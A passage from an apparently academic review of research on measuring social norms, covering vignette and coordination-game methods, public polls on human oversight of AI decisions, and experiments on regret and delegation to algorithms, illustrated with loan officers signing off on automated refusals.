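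### The nine-country experiment

*In science we (should) trust* (Bicchieri, Fatas and colleagues, 2021) used the two-by-two design to study social distancing and staying at home early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It surveyed 11,558 people online in late April and early May 2020, in the United States, Mexico, Colombia, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Italy, China and South Korea. Each respondent read about somebody like them in a country very similar to their own, where either "most" or "few" residents were complying with the two measures and either "most" or "few" believed that people should comply. Respondents then rated from 1 to 10 how likely the person was to follow each measure.

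| What the story said | Staying at home | Social distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Most comply, most think one should | 7.57 | 7.63 |
| Few comply, most think one should | 6.06 | 6.08 |
| Most comply, few think one should | 5.77 | 5.78 |
| Few comply, few think one should | 4.93 | 4.88 |

Ratings were about 2.7 points higher when both expectations were high than when both were low, a difference of roughly one standard deviation of the answers. This is a rise of about 55%, but the percentage is harder to interpret because the scale starts at 1. High normative expectations alone raised the ratings by a little over one point, and high empirical expectations alone by slightly less than one.

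The two separate effects add up to about three quarters of the joint rise, and the interaction accounts for the rest, about 0.65 points. This puts the result between the third and fifth rows in the table of patterns. Both expectations clearly affected the predictions, but many respondents seem to have thought that one alone would make some difference.

The size of the joint effect also varied by country, from about 30% in South Korea to about 85% in Spain. In South Korea, ratings with approval but no compliance did not differ significantly from ratings with both, as in the fourth row. In Germany, compliance without approval had the larger effect. The nine-country results do not show a general pattern of empirical expectations dominating when they conflict with normative ones, although Bicchieri drew that conclusion from an earlier money-sharing experiment.

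A change in what others do can also change what is in a person's own interest. If few people stay at home, the virus spreads faster and a cautious person has more reason to stay in. This effect would have lowered the ratings when compliance was high, so it can't explain why they rose. But respondents may have taken high compliance as a sign that the disease was dangerous, and the stories did not rule this out.

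Responses also varied with trust in scientists. When both expectations were high, respondents who trusted scientists gave an average of 7.80 for social distancing, compared with 6.35 among those who did not. When both were low, the averages were close, at 4.91 and 4.63. The researchers could not assign trust at random, so other differences between the groups may be responsible. A plausible explanation is that expectations have more influence on people who believe the practice works. If so, a loan officer who doubts that her reviews catch errors might respond less to her colleagues' expectations.

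Bicchieri and colleagues compared the predictions with what the same people reported about themselves. They grouped respondents by whether both of their own expectations were above or below their country's median. Before lockdown, respondents with high expectations reported more compliance than those with low expectations in every country, although the difference for staying at home in Mexico was not statistically significant.

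This is a weak check on the vignettes. People who complied may have assumed that others did too, which would produce the same correlation even if expectations had no effect. Respondents may also have overstated their compliance. More than a fifth said they had begun to comply after lockdown, but phone location data from the United States suggested that lockdowns increased the share of people staying at home by only about 5%.

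### Paying people to agree on what is appropriate

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a different method that economists often use to measure norms. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers then pick one action at random and pay those who gave its most common rating. Participants therefore do best by giving the rating they expect from others, even if they disagree with it. The scale has no neutral option because participants might all choose it just to match one another.

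In the original study, 199 people rated ways for one person to divide $10 with a stranger. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1. Keeping $8 scored −0.44 if the person started with all the money and gave $2 away, but −0.67 if both started with $5 and the person took $3. The final amounts were the same, but participants judged taking $3 more harshly than giving only $2.

The researchers then used the scores to predict the choices of other people who played for real money. They assumed that the value of an action *a* to a person is

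*u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)*

Here *π(a)* is the money the person gets, *V* is how much she values it, *N(a)* is the action's score and *γ* is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Across several experiments, participants were willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

A bank could use this method to learn whether its officers agree that skipping a review is considered inappropriate, but not whether they personally think it is. Under pluralistic ignorance, officers who privately see nothing wrong with skipping would still rate it as inappropriate, because they expect their colleagues to do so, and would collect the payment for matching. The bank also couldn't tell from the ratings whether officers expect their colleagues to sign, or whether they would stop signing if that expectation changed. Officers might also match one another's answers by recalling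 the staff manual, and the ratings would then describe a formal rule.

Charness and colleagues conclude that this kind of method works especially well when one norm dominates. A bank may have two competing norms if some officers think a good colleague reads every file and others think she keeps the queue moving. Because the method pays participants for guessing the most common answer, an officer in the minority has a reason to hide her view.

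The choice of raters can also matter. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that ratings in a money-sharing game were stable whether the raters were deciders, recipients or bystanders. In workplaces, ratings may depend more on the rater's role. Krupka and Weber describe a study that used their method at a financial firm to compare the norms of advisers and their supervisors, and linked mismatches to job dissatisfaction.

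### Do vignette answers predict conduct?

Random assignment shows that a story changed respondents' predictions, but not that the same change would alter real behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tested this with German employers. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for real apprenticeships and recorded which led to invitations. Eight weeks later, they surveyed the same employers about very similar applicants, disclosing that these were invented. The 480 who completed the survey each rated eight profiles and then chose whom to invite.

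The applicants differed in ethnic background and in whether they had dropped out of higher education. Forster and Neugebauer expected the survey results to match real invitations more closely for education, since employers may hide ethnic discrimination but have little reason to hide a preference about schooling. The results matched poorly for both traits. Excluding respondents who were prone to socially desirable answers or who made little effort did not solve the problem.

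Pickett (2025) rejects the comparison in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*. Pickett lists differences between the applications and the survey profiles, including the applicants' names and photographs, so employers may have been responding to different information. Forster and Neugebauer reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that the two methods can never be identical, because a field experiment would make no sense if employers knew that the applicants were fictitious. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, also lists a 2025 reanalysis by Schimke and colleagues, which emphasises that the effects vary.

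Other studies suggest that the accuracy of vignettes depends on the decision. *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, a conference paper by Möller and Petzold, reviews 16 comparisons of vignette answers with observed behaviour. Where acting is easy or norms are weak, vignettes often identify what influences people but overstate how many will act. Where norms are strong and acting is difficult, as in hiring discrimination and regulatory compliance, vignettes can get both the influences and the numbers wrong. Sign-off may well belong to this second group, because a careful review takes time and an officer may not want to admit that she would skip it.

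Unlike the German employers, who predicted their own decisions, Bicchieri's respondents predict someone else's. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that asking about someone else reduces social desirability bias, because people can say that a stranger would break a rule without admitting anything about themselves. The employers also judged applicants' traits rather than colleagues' expectations, so the study of them is only indirect evidence about vignettes that vary expectations.

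Asking about someone else creates a different problem, because respondents may not think that other people are like them. Before lockdown, about 74% of those in the nine-country survey said they practised social distancing, but on average they estimated that only 45% of their fellow residents did. Some probably exaggerated their own compliance. Others may sincerely have believed that they were more responsible than most people, and such a respondent might predict that a character would follow the crowd while intending not to do so herself. If loan officers made the same distinction, a vignette would measure their beliefs about how other officers behave, and could suggest a social norm even if most officers would keep signing on their own.

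## Does public demand for a human decision-maker show that there is a norm?

Most Americans do not want AI to make important decisions about people without supervision. This preference does not show that there is a social norm of sign-off, because such a norm would depend on what signers expect of one another.

### What the polls asked

In summer 2026 the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor asked about AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Willingness was higher in a YouGov poll a few weeks earlier, in which a quarter of Americans said they would let AI decide on their own loan application. Two other polls, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and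 Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), asked about permission and worry.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | 5 July to 1 August 2026; 5,154 US adults | What respondents would allow AI to do in the five kinds of decision | Under 10% would allow an unsupervised final call; 45–54% would allow no AI at all |
| YouGov, June | 26 to 29 June 2026; 1,126 US adult citizens | Willingness to let AI decide on one's own mortgage or loan "without human oversight" | 25% definitely or probably willing |
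| YouGov, January | 8 to 10 January 2026; 1,133 US adult citizens | Whether AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to offer advice on investments and finance | 40% should; 35% should not |
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025; 1,509 US adults | "How concerned are you" about "loss of human oversight in AI use" | 85% at least somewhat concerned |

People can oppose machines that decide alone without wanting sign-off. About half of the Rutgers respondents said AI should have no part in these decisions, so they would presumably object to the bank's model even if an officer approved every refusal. Another 34% would let AI assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would accept this for parole. That sounds more like decision support than sign-off. Some respondents might count an officer's approval of a finished refusal as assistance, though, while others might say the machine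 had decided.

Broader survey questions are even weaker evidence about sign-off. About eight in ten US adults consider it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone who gives this answer may be thinking of powerful models that escape their developers' control, and have no opinion on whether loan officers should sign off on automated decisions. Americans also largely oppose healthcare AI that works without human oversight (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

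In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, majorities of Americans already found it unacceptable to use algorithms for decisions with real consequences for people. Pew's later *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring* reported that a large majority opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, while opinion on letting it review applications was more mixed.

But people's preferences can change with experience. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) found that preferences depended on whether people had previously encountered computers making that kind of decision. Some interventions that imitated such exposure made participants more open to AI. This might mean that people accept whatever they believe is common practice, which would be an effect of empirical expectations. Exposure could also make the technology less strange or give people evidence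 that it works.

In YouGov's June poll, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase for them without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so this difference does not show that using AI changes people's minds.

### Why the two loan figures differ

Rutgers and YouGov surveyed Americans within weeks of each other, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain why one found under 10% and the other 25%. The gap is also much larger than YouGov's 3.8-point margin of error. Differences between the samples may have contributed, because neither pollster sampled the population at random, though both weighted the responses to resemble it.

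The answer options could explain part of the gap. YouGov's 25% combines people who were "definitely" and "probably" willing. Rutgers also reports how many people would let AI assist without making the final decision. For example, someone might accept an automatic loan decision if they could phone the bank about a mistake. They might tell YouGov that they are "probably" willing, but choose AI assistance if a pollster offered it as a compromise.

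YouGov also asked people about their own mortgage or loan, whereas the Rutgers results concern what people would allow in such decisions generally. Someone with a good credit record may be happy to have software assess her application but still worry about how it would affect other applicants. Americans seem to consider AI more dangerous to others than to themselves. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% considered it that risky for themselves.

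Answers can also depend on what respondents think "AI" means. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* attributes conflicting poll results to these different understandings of the term. Someone who pictures a chatbot may answer a question about loans differently from someone who pictures a credit-scoring model. No one appears to have randomly assigned people from the same population to the Rutgers and YouGov questions, which would show how much of the loan gap comes from wording.

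### What the answers measure

A respondent who says that AI should not be used for loans expresses a personal normative belief. YouGov asked for such a belief directly in its January question. Its June question was about willingness, which may reflect only what a person thinks is best for herself.

Even when respondents clearly say what should happen, they may be thinking of the duties of someone other than the person who signs off. YouGov's January question was about what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, so the answers mainly concern what lawmakers and technology companies should do. Someone could want a ban on automatic loan refusals without considering whether a loan officer has a duty to sign off on each refusal.

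Many people may want human involvement because they expect machines to make mistakes. Fewer than 30% of respondents in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey thought generative AI makes the right decisions without human supervision. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026. The share who think so fell for several tasks, such as giving financial advice, but barely changed for hiring recommendations. People who object only to errors should become more willing to do without human involvement as they come to trust the machine.

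Worry is even harder to interpret, because a person can be uncomfortable with a practice without thinking that anyone has a duty to prevent it. Verasight's 85% includes 27% who were only "somewhat concerned" about losing human oversight. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that between 56% and 74% of Americans would be at least somewhat uncomfortable with each of five possible uses of AI agents.

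None of these polls reports what respondents think other people do or approve of. A pollster could find out by adding a question such as "Of 100 people taking this survey, how many do you think said AI should not decide on loans?" Experimenters can instead give respondents information about others. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) did this in *Would I regret being different?*, using a story about an employee choosing between an AI tool and a senior analyst.

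The missing answers cannot be inferred from the published percentages, because people often misjudge one another. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) builds on research that has repeatedly found gaps between actual and perceived support for climate action. People also tend to underestimate how favourably others view AI. If loan officers made the same mistake about their colleagues, they might overestimate how many think a person should approve every refusal. They could then keep signing refusals because of pluralistic ignorance.

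### How much is a person's involvement worth to people?

People can tell a pollster that they want a human involved in a decision without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random, so a system with more human involvement might also cost more or make more mistakes. The researchers can then estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

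Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents chose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing permit applications, five times for work visas and five times for residents' parking permits. For half the respondents, officials had little discretion over parking permits, which depended on where the applicant lived. For the other half, officials had a lot of discretion and gave permits based on need and caring responsibilities.

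The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that respondents chose a system.

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's share of the decision rises from 0% to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official's share of the decision rises from 0% to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
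| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Human involvement had a small effect. Of the six estimates for it in the table, only the four-point increase for visas is statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect on perceived fairness was even smaller. Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal all mattered more.

The comparison with accuracy and cost depends on the ranges that Horvath and colleagues chose. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts errors from 20 per 100 decisions to one, and the higher cost is ten times the lower one. Smaller changes would probably have had smaller effects. The result for appeals is less open to this objection, because applicants either have the right to appeal or do not. Respondents seem to have cared more about being able to challenge a decision than about how much of it an official made.

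They may still have cared about sign-off. In every version of the experiment, an administrator processed the application, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. The lowest level of human involvement could therefore describe an official who approves whatever the computer produces. Horvath and colleagues measured the value of giving that official a larger share of the decision, but did not compare systems with and without a signer.

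If people want human involvement only to protect against errors, it should matter less to them when the algorithm is more accurate. Horvath and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Human involvement also did little to compensate for a missing right to appeal. The main exception was that when officials had little discretion over parking permits, a price of £100 put people off less if officials made 75% of the decision, perhaps because respondents thought human work was worth paying for. But human involvement had such a small effect overall that the experiment could easily have missed differences in why people valued it.

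In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) showed 1,213 adults in the United States five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random on nine features, and participants judged how acceptable, fair and efficient each proposal was. Human involvement made the algorithms more acceptable, as did explaining decisions, notifying the people affected and offering them a hearing. The type of programme mattered most for acceptability and fairness, while accuracy mattered most for efficiency.

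Haim and Yogev suggest that these four features appeal to people because they treat the decision subject as an individual. If so, a signer who never reads the file would provide little of what people want, and a good appeals process might provide much of it without any sign-off. The Rutgers poll also shows public interest in notice, with 76% wanting companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers.

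In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much a machine and a person contributed to decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants wanted a high degree of human involvement, but did not seem to care much whether a person did all the work or a machine did most of it. This finding fits sign-off better than the UK results do, if the signer actually reviews the decision.

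### When human involvement makes a decision less acceptable

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's Health Code system used an algorithm to assess people's infection risk, and officials could intervene in the result. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, found that people who were confident a quarantine decision was wrong in their own case were less likely to call it reasonable when officials had been involved than when a big-data model had made it alone. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

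Full automation was particularly likely to seem more legitimate to ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, a status that can limit access to public services in cities. Communist Party members tended to take the opposite view. *Power in the Loop* suggests that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while Party members expected to benefit from officials' discretion.

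The result may also reflect how people judge mistakes. An official who confirms an obviously wrong quarantine had a chance to correct it and did not, so people may find the decision less reasonable than the same error by a machine. People in a democracy could react the same way. Because the study covered only one country and only decisions that people thought were wrong, it cannot show how much of the result is due to authoritarian government.

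The UK experiment is a weak parallel. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents did not favour having them make most of the decision. Horvath and colleagues suggest that trust in the specific part of government may matter, but they did not test this.

How fair people think a decision is can also depend on which person makes it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people and then ran an experiment with 223 participants about algorithms that enforce policies. The human decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest participants thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair they thought the decision was. The type of model and the source of its data did not affect how able or honest they thought the decision-maker was.

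People may prefer a machine if they have little confidence in the human alternative. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international Global Dialogues surveys, 37% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government, according to Agnew, the project's research director. Whether people think a person should decide may therefore depend on whom they imagine deciding. For example, a loan applicant who expects the officer to be prejudiced has reason to prefer that no one sign off on the model's decision.

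### From decision subjects to signers

Applicants' opinions directly affect a loan officer's normative expectations only if applicants belong to her reference network. If they do not, and her colleagues all think her review is a waste of time, she may expect disapproval for holding up the queue even if 90% of applicants want a person to approve each refusal.

Public opinion could still influence her indirectly. Applicants' complaints might convince her supervisor that officers have a duty to review every refusal, and the supervisor might make this clear to her. She may also infer her colleagues' opinions from the polls, reasoning that if nine in ten Americans oppose unsupervised AI decisions on loans, most people in her office probably do too.

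Public demand for a human decision-maker may not show that there is a norm, because people's preferences can change when they have to make the decision themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could also delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. In some versions, the researchers actually paid out one donation in ten.

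In a study of 800 people, most of them students, 17% delegated a decision when they could delegate to an AI, and 7% did when they could delegate to a person. In broader samples from Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to an AI and 18% to a person. When the donation was real, delegation to AI rose from 26% to 30%, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. Participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions slightly higher when they could delegate a real donation to it. Hüholt and Szech argue that people adjust their beliefs about AI to justify giving up responsibility.

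The experiment suggests that people who oppose AI decisions in a poll may find them more attractive when they are responsible for the decision themselves. It does not show that people in charge generally prefer to let machines decide, since most participants kept the decision for themselves. It also compared an AI with another participant who had no special expertise. A loan officer could easily delegate by approving the model's refusals without reading them. Hüholt and Szech also cite Freisinger and Schneider's (2024) study of a fictional layoff, in which people affected by the decision favoured human decision-makers, while those who delegated to AI mainly wanted relief from responsibility.

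Officers may also believe that AI could replace their colleagues more easily than it could replace them. In YouGov's June poll, 49% of American workers said AI definitely could not do their job as well as they could, but only 23% said this about most other people's jobs. An officer who thinks this way may sign because she believes her own review is essential, and may continue even if her colleagues stop. She would then be acting on confidence in her own judgement rather than following a social norm.

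Some experiments have measured how observers reward or punish people who delegate to machines. This is closer to the stronger version of a normative expectation, in which others may enforce the rule. The results that Hüholt and Szech review are mixed. Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Feier and colleagues (2021) found that observers punished people less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine. Neither result shows what loan officers expect from their colleagues, who may judge an unread file differently from these observers.

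Public opinion probably has a more direct effect on the executives who decide whether a bank has signers. If they keep signers because customers would otherwise go elsewhere, they are acting out of self-interest and might drop the signers if customers stopped caring. Researchers cannot learn from a customer survey whether executives also keep signers because of what they expect of one another, so they would have to ask the executives.

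## Do people choose between a human and an AI according to what others do?

Opinion polls record whether people want a human or a machine to decide, but not whether that preference depends on what others choose. Several research teams have tested this by telling participants which is the usual choice, and participants generally view AI more favourably when its use is common. However, most of these experiments measure regret or judgements about a mistake, and none includes a person who approves a machine's decision before it takes effect.

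### Regret after an unusual choice

People often judge an algorithm more harshly than a human who makes the same mistakes, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Part of this aversion may be a reluctance to do something unusual, because humans normally decide in many of the tasks that researchers have studied, such as university admissions. *Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) reports five experiments by Bogard and Suzanne Shu that separate this reluctance from an aversion to algorithms themselves.

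Bogard and Shu based their predictions on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. A bad outcome hurts more when a person can easily imagine having acted differently, which is easier after an unusual act. If a hitchhiker robs a driver, most people expect the driver to feel more regret if he normally never picks up hitchhikers than if he often does. A "norm" in this theory is what is normal, and it can be a person's own routine. An officer who has read every file for ten years might regret skipping one even if she had no colleagues.

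In the first experiment, 1,168 Americans read about Smith, whose doctor suspects a rare blood condition. Either a doctor or a computer algorithm can analyse Smith's blood. Some participants read that a doctor nearly always does this, and others read that an algorithm nearly always does. Smith chooses one of them and gets a negative result, which weeks later turns out to be wrong. Participants then rated how much Smith would regret the choice, from 0 to 6.

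They expected Smith to feel 1.14 points more regret after making the unusual choice, and 0.58 points more after choosing the algorithm. Choosing the algorithm added 1.72 points of expected regret when doctors usually did the analysis, while choosing the doctor added 0.55 points when algorithms usually did it.

In the second experiment, 548 people were given the same story and were also asked whom they would choose for a test of their own. The table gives the averages implied by the published regressions. The percentages leave out people who had no preference.

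| Who usually does the analysis | Who made the mistake | Smith's expected regret (0–6) | Would choose the algorithm themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Doctor | 3.3 | 28% |
| Doctor | Algorithm | 4.8 | 4% |
| Algorithm | Doctor | 3.9 | 76% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.0 | 44% |

The results for regret were weaker this time. When algorithms were usual, participants expected about the same regret whether Smith had chosen an algorithm or a human. Overall, making the unusual choice added 0.73 points to expected regret and choosing an algorithm added 0.80, so going against the usual procedure no longer mattered more than choosing an algorithm.

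Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm when algorithms usually did the analysis. After a doctor's mistake, 28% chose it if doctors usually did the analysis, compared with 76% if algorithms did. After an algorithm's mistake, the shares were 4% and 44%. Expected regret accounted for only about a sixth of this effect.

Participants may have taken common use as a sign of quality. They read that the usual procedure was 99% accurate but saw no figure for the alternative. Someone who picks the usual procedure because it seems more accurate is making what Bicchieri and colleagues call a rational response. She would pick the alternative if she learned that it made fewer mistakes, even if nobody else used it.

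A laboratory's usual procedure is also a default, which Smith has to make an effort to avoid. People tend to blame themselves more for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow by doing nothing, and Bogard and Shu acknowledge that this could explain part of their results. If so, participants may have been reacting to Smith's departure from a default rather than to what other patients do.

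### Choices with money at stake

In the fifth experiment, 911 people chose a forecaster to predict how well baseball players would do in their professional careers. Each participant first saw ten predictions, supposedly from either a talent scout or an algorithm, along with how the players had performed. The predictions were the same in both cases. Participants then read either that professional teams mostly relied on scouts or that they mostly relied on algorithms. Finally, they chose which forecaster's predictions would determine their bonus, which was 10 cents for each prediction that was close enough.

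Participants had about 6.6 times the odds of abandoning the forecaster they had seen if they read that baseball teams mostly relied on the other kind. Because the choice affected participants' pay, this is better evidence of how people act than a regret rating, but it is not much better evidence of a norm. Teams have strong reasons to find out which forecasts work, so a participant who wanted the bonus had good reason to copy them.

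The other two experiments provide less evidence. In one, 469 people read a story about a football betting pool and expected 0.76 points more regret after an unusual choice of forecaster. In the other, 390 people read about two passengers who missed their flights, one after taking a cab driver's detour and the other after taking one suggested by Google Maps. Even so, 72% said they would use Google Maps in a similar situation, about the same share as in a separate group that had not read about any failures.

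The people who considered it normal to navigate by Google Maps were also the most willing to use it. But they may have assumed that others shared their preference.

### The new employee at the consulting firm

*Would I regret being different?* reports a version of the experiment set in an office. The participants, 245 UK residents, imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis for a client. In the story, the new employee is unsure how to start and sees what their colleagues, or their superior, usually do, which is either to consult an AI tool or to ask a senior analyst. The employee then does one or the other, and the client is disappointed with the report.

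The researchers varied the usual choice, who set the example and what the employee did, with two options for each. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions and then answered five questions about their regret. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

Using AI added 0.89 points of regret, and going against the usual choice added 0.25. The researchers had expected the unusual choice to matter more, as it did in Bogard and Shu's first experiment, where it had about twice the effect of the algorithm. They suggest the results may differ because of the wording of their regret questions or the lower stakes, since a poor market analysis is less serious than a missed illness.

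The next table combines the versions with colleagues and those with a superior.

| What the employee did | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Asked an analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

The results did support two of the researchers' other hypotheses about the usual choice: that going against it increases regret, and that using AI adds less regret when AI is the usual choice (an interaction effect). These are largely the same result expressed in two ways.

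To see why, let *A* be 1 if the employee used AI and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be 1 if others usually use AI and 0 otherwise. The employee went against the usual choice if exactly one of the two equals 1. A variable *C* that is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest can be written as

*C = A + N − 2AN*

If going against the usual choice adds *b* points of regret, the term *bC* contains −2*bAN*, so the interaction is −2*b*. With *b* = 0.25, the interaction should be about −0.50, and the researchers found −0.52. The regression with the interaction is slightly more flexible, so the match need not be exact, but the interaction adds little evidence to the first result. It also adds little in Bogard and Shu's first experiment, where it was 2.27 points, about twice the 1.14 points for an unusual choice.

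The effect was also larger among participants who had used AI, which neither number reflects. Their regret was 0.41 points lower if others used it too, while regret among those who had asked an analyst hardly differed (3.19 and 3.25). If people simply disliked being different, they should also have felt more regret after asking an analyst in an office where everyone used AI. Bogard and Shu's second experiment found an effect in both directions, although it was larger for the algorithm (0.9 points) than for the doctor (0.5 points).

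Participants' written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. Those who had asked an analyst in an office that used AI often blamed the analyst for the poor report, which may have spared them some regret. People who had used AI had no expert to blame, but if everyone else used it, they could at least say it was standard practice.

Some answers also show that motives are hard to separate. One participant saw everyone using AI and concluded that it was "tried, tested and trusted", which is a belief about quality. Another worried about being "negatively judged" if colleagues found out about the AI, which is close to a normative expectation, although the story didn't mention what colleagues thought. Participants had evidently inferred opinions from behavior. Some of Bicchieri's respondents may likewise infer one from the other when a vignette describes only behavior or only opinions.

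Regret did not differ significantly between people whose example came from colleagues and those whose example came from a superior. It was 0.16 points higher in the versions with a superior, but this figure combines people who followed the example with people who did not, so it doesn't show whether going against a superior causes more regret than going against colleagues. The averages for the eight versions suggest that it does not, since going against either raised regret by about 0.2 points. With only 22 to 36 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

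The story also gave the superior little chance to influence the employee, who sees how the superior works but receives no instructions and faces no reprimand. A loan officer's supervisor can give both, so this result is weak evidence about who belongs to the officer's reference network.

Other research suggests that people follow common use for reasons beyond what it indicates about quality. *Would I regret being different?* reports a 2018 finding by Alexander and colleagues that seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy did. But people may have found the example of others easier to understand or believe than an accuracy figure, so they may still have copied others to get better results.

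### Mistakes by the unconventional choice

A loan officer may expect others to judge her mistakes more harshly if she reached her decisions in an unusual way. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies of such judgements with 1,199 Americans. In the first, a college tests either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who never graduated. The officer or algorithm misses 16 of the 30. In the second, an analyst or an algorithm misses 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

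Participants also learned which option was conventional. The conventional option had been in use for ten years, 85% of the industry relied on it, and the organisation's system depended on it. Participants then rated how serious and how worrying the mistakes were, from 1 to 6.

Participants judged mistakes somewhat more harshly when the decision-maker was unconventional. The admissions officer's average rating was 4.23 when human officers were conventional and 4.60 when algorithms were. The algorithm's average rating was 4.91 when algorithms were conventional and 5.01 when human officers were. Differences were similar in the loudspeaker study, at 0.25 points for the human and 0.20 for the algorithm. A conventional algorithm still got harsher ratings than an unconventional human for the same mistakes.

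Convention had a much larger effect when participants had to recommend either a human or an algorithm for future use. The table shows the share who recommended the human.

| Study | Who made the mistakes | Human is conventional | Algorithm is conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 18% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 89% | 81% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 7% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 94% | 69% |

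When a human had made the mistakes, support for humans was about 40 points lower if the convention was to use algorithms than if it was to use humans. When an algorithm had made them, most participants recommended humans under either convention, and in the admissions study the convention changed the result by only 8 or 9 points. Many people seem willing to forgive a human's mistakes when using humans is the convention, but not an algorithm's mistakes when using algorithms is.

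This does not show that people follow the majority, because the researchers changed three things at once. The 85% figure describes what others do, but a ten-year history also suggests that the method works, and a system that depends on it would be hard to change. A participant might recommend the conventional option for either of the last two reasons without caring how many others use it. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have assumed that the conventional option performs best.

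Participants were advising an organisation, so these results apply more to the executive who decides whether a bank has signers than to the signers themselves. An executive might keep signers who miss errors if most other banks have signers, and replace the same signers if most do not. The studies make this plausible, but an executive has to consider costs, regulators and customers, which participants could ignore.

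### What people expect others to find appropriate

None of these experiments told participants what others approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured approval using Krupka and Weber's method, which pays participants for giving the most common rating. The study compared two cases: a person decides how to divide money, or delegates the decision to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

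In the first of the two experiments, 1,153 people in the UK rated the appropriateness of all 11 ways to divide £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game, where the recipient has to accept whatever the other side gives. An equal split got the highest average rating whether a person or a language model chose it. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the language model chose them, by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The exceptions were the three splits that gave the recipient at least £8.

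The equal split scored about 0.20 lower when the language model chose it. Selfishness cannot explain this, because both sides got the same amount. Participants may have expected others to disapprove of leaving such a decision to a machine at all, but that does not fully explain the result, because the most generous splits did not also score lower.

The second experiment used an ultimatum game, in which the other side can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. Their ratings did not differ significantly between rejections by a person and rejections by a language model. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money if a language model rather than a person had made it, perhaps because the model was giving away too much of its user's money. For offers of half or less, the ratings did not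 differ significantly by who had made the offer.

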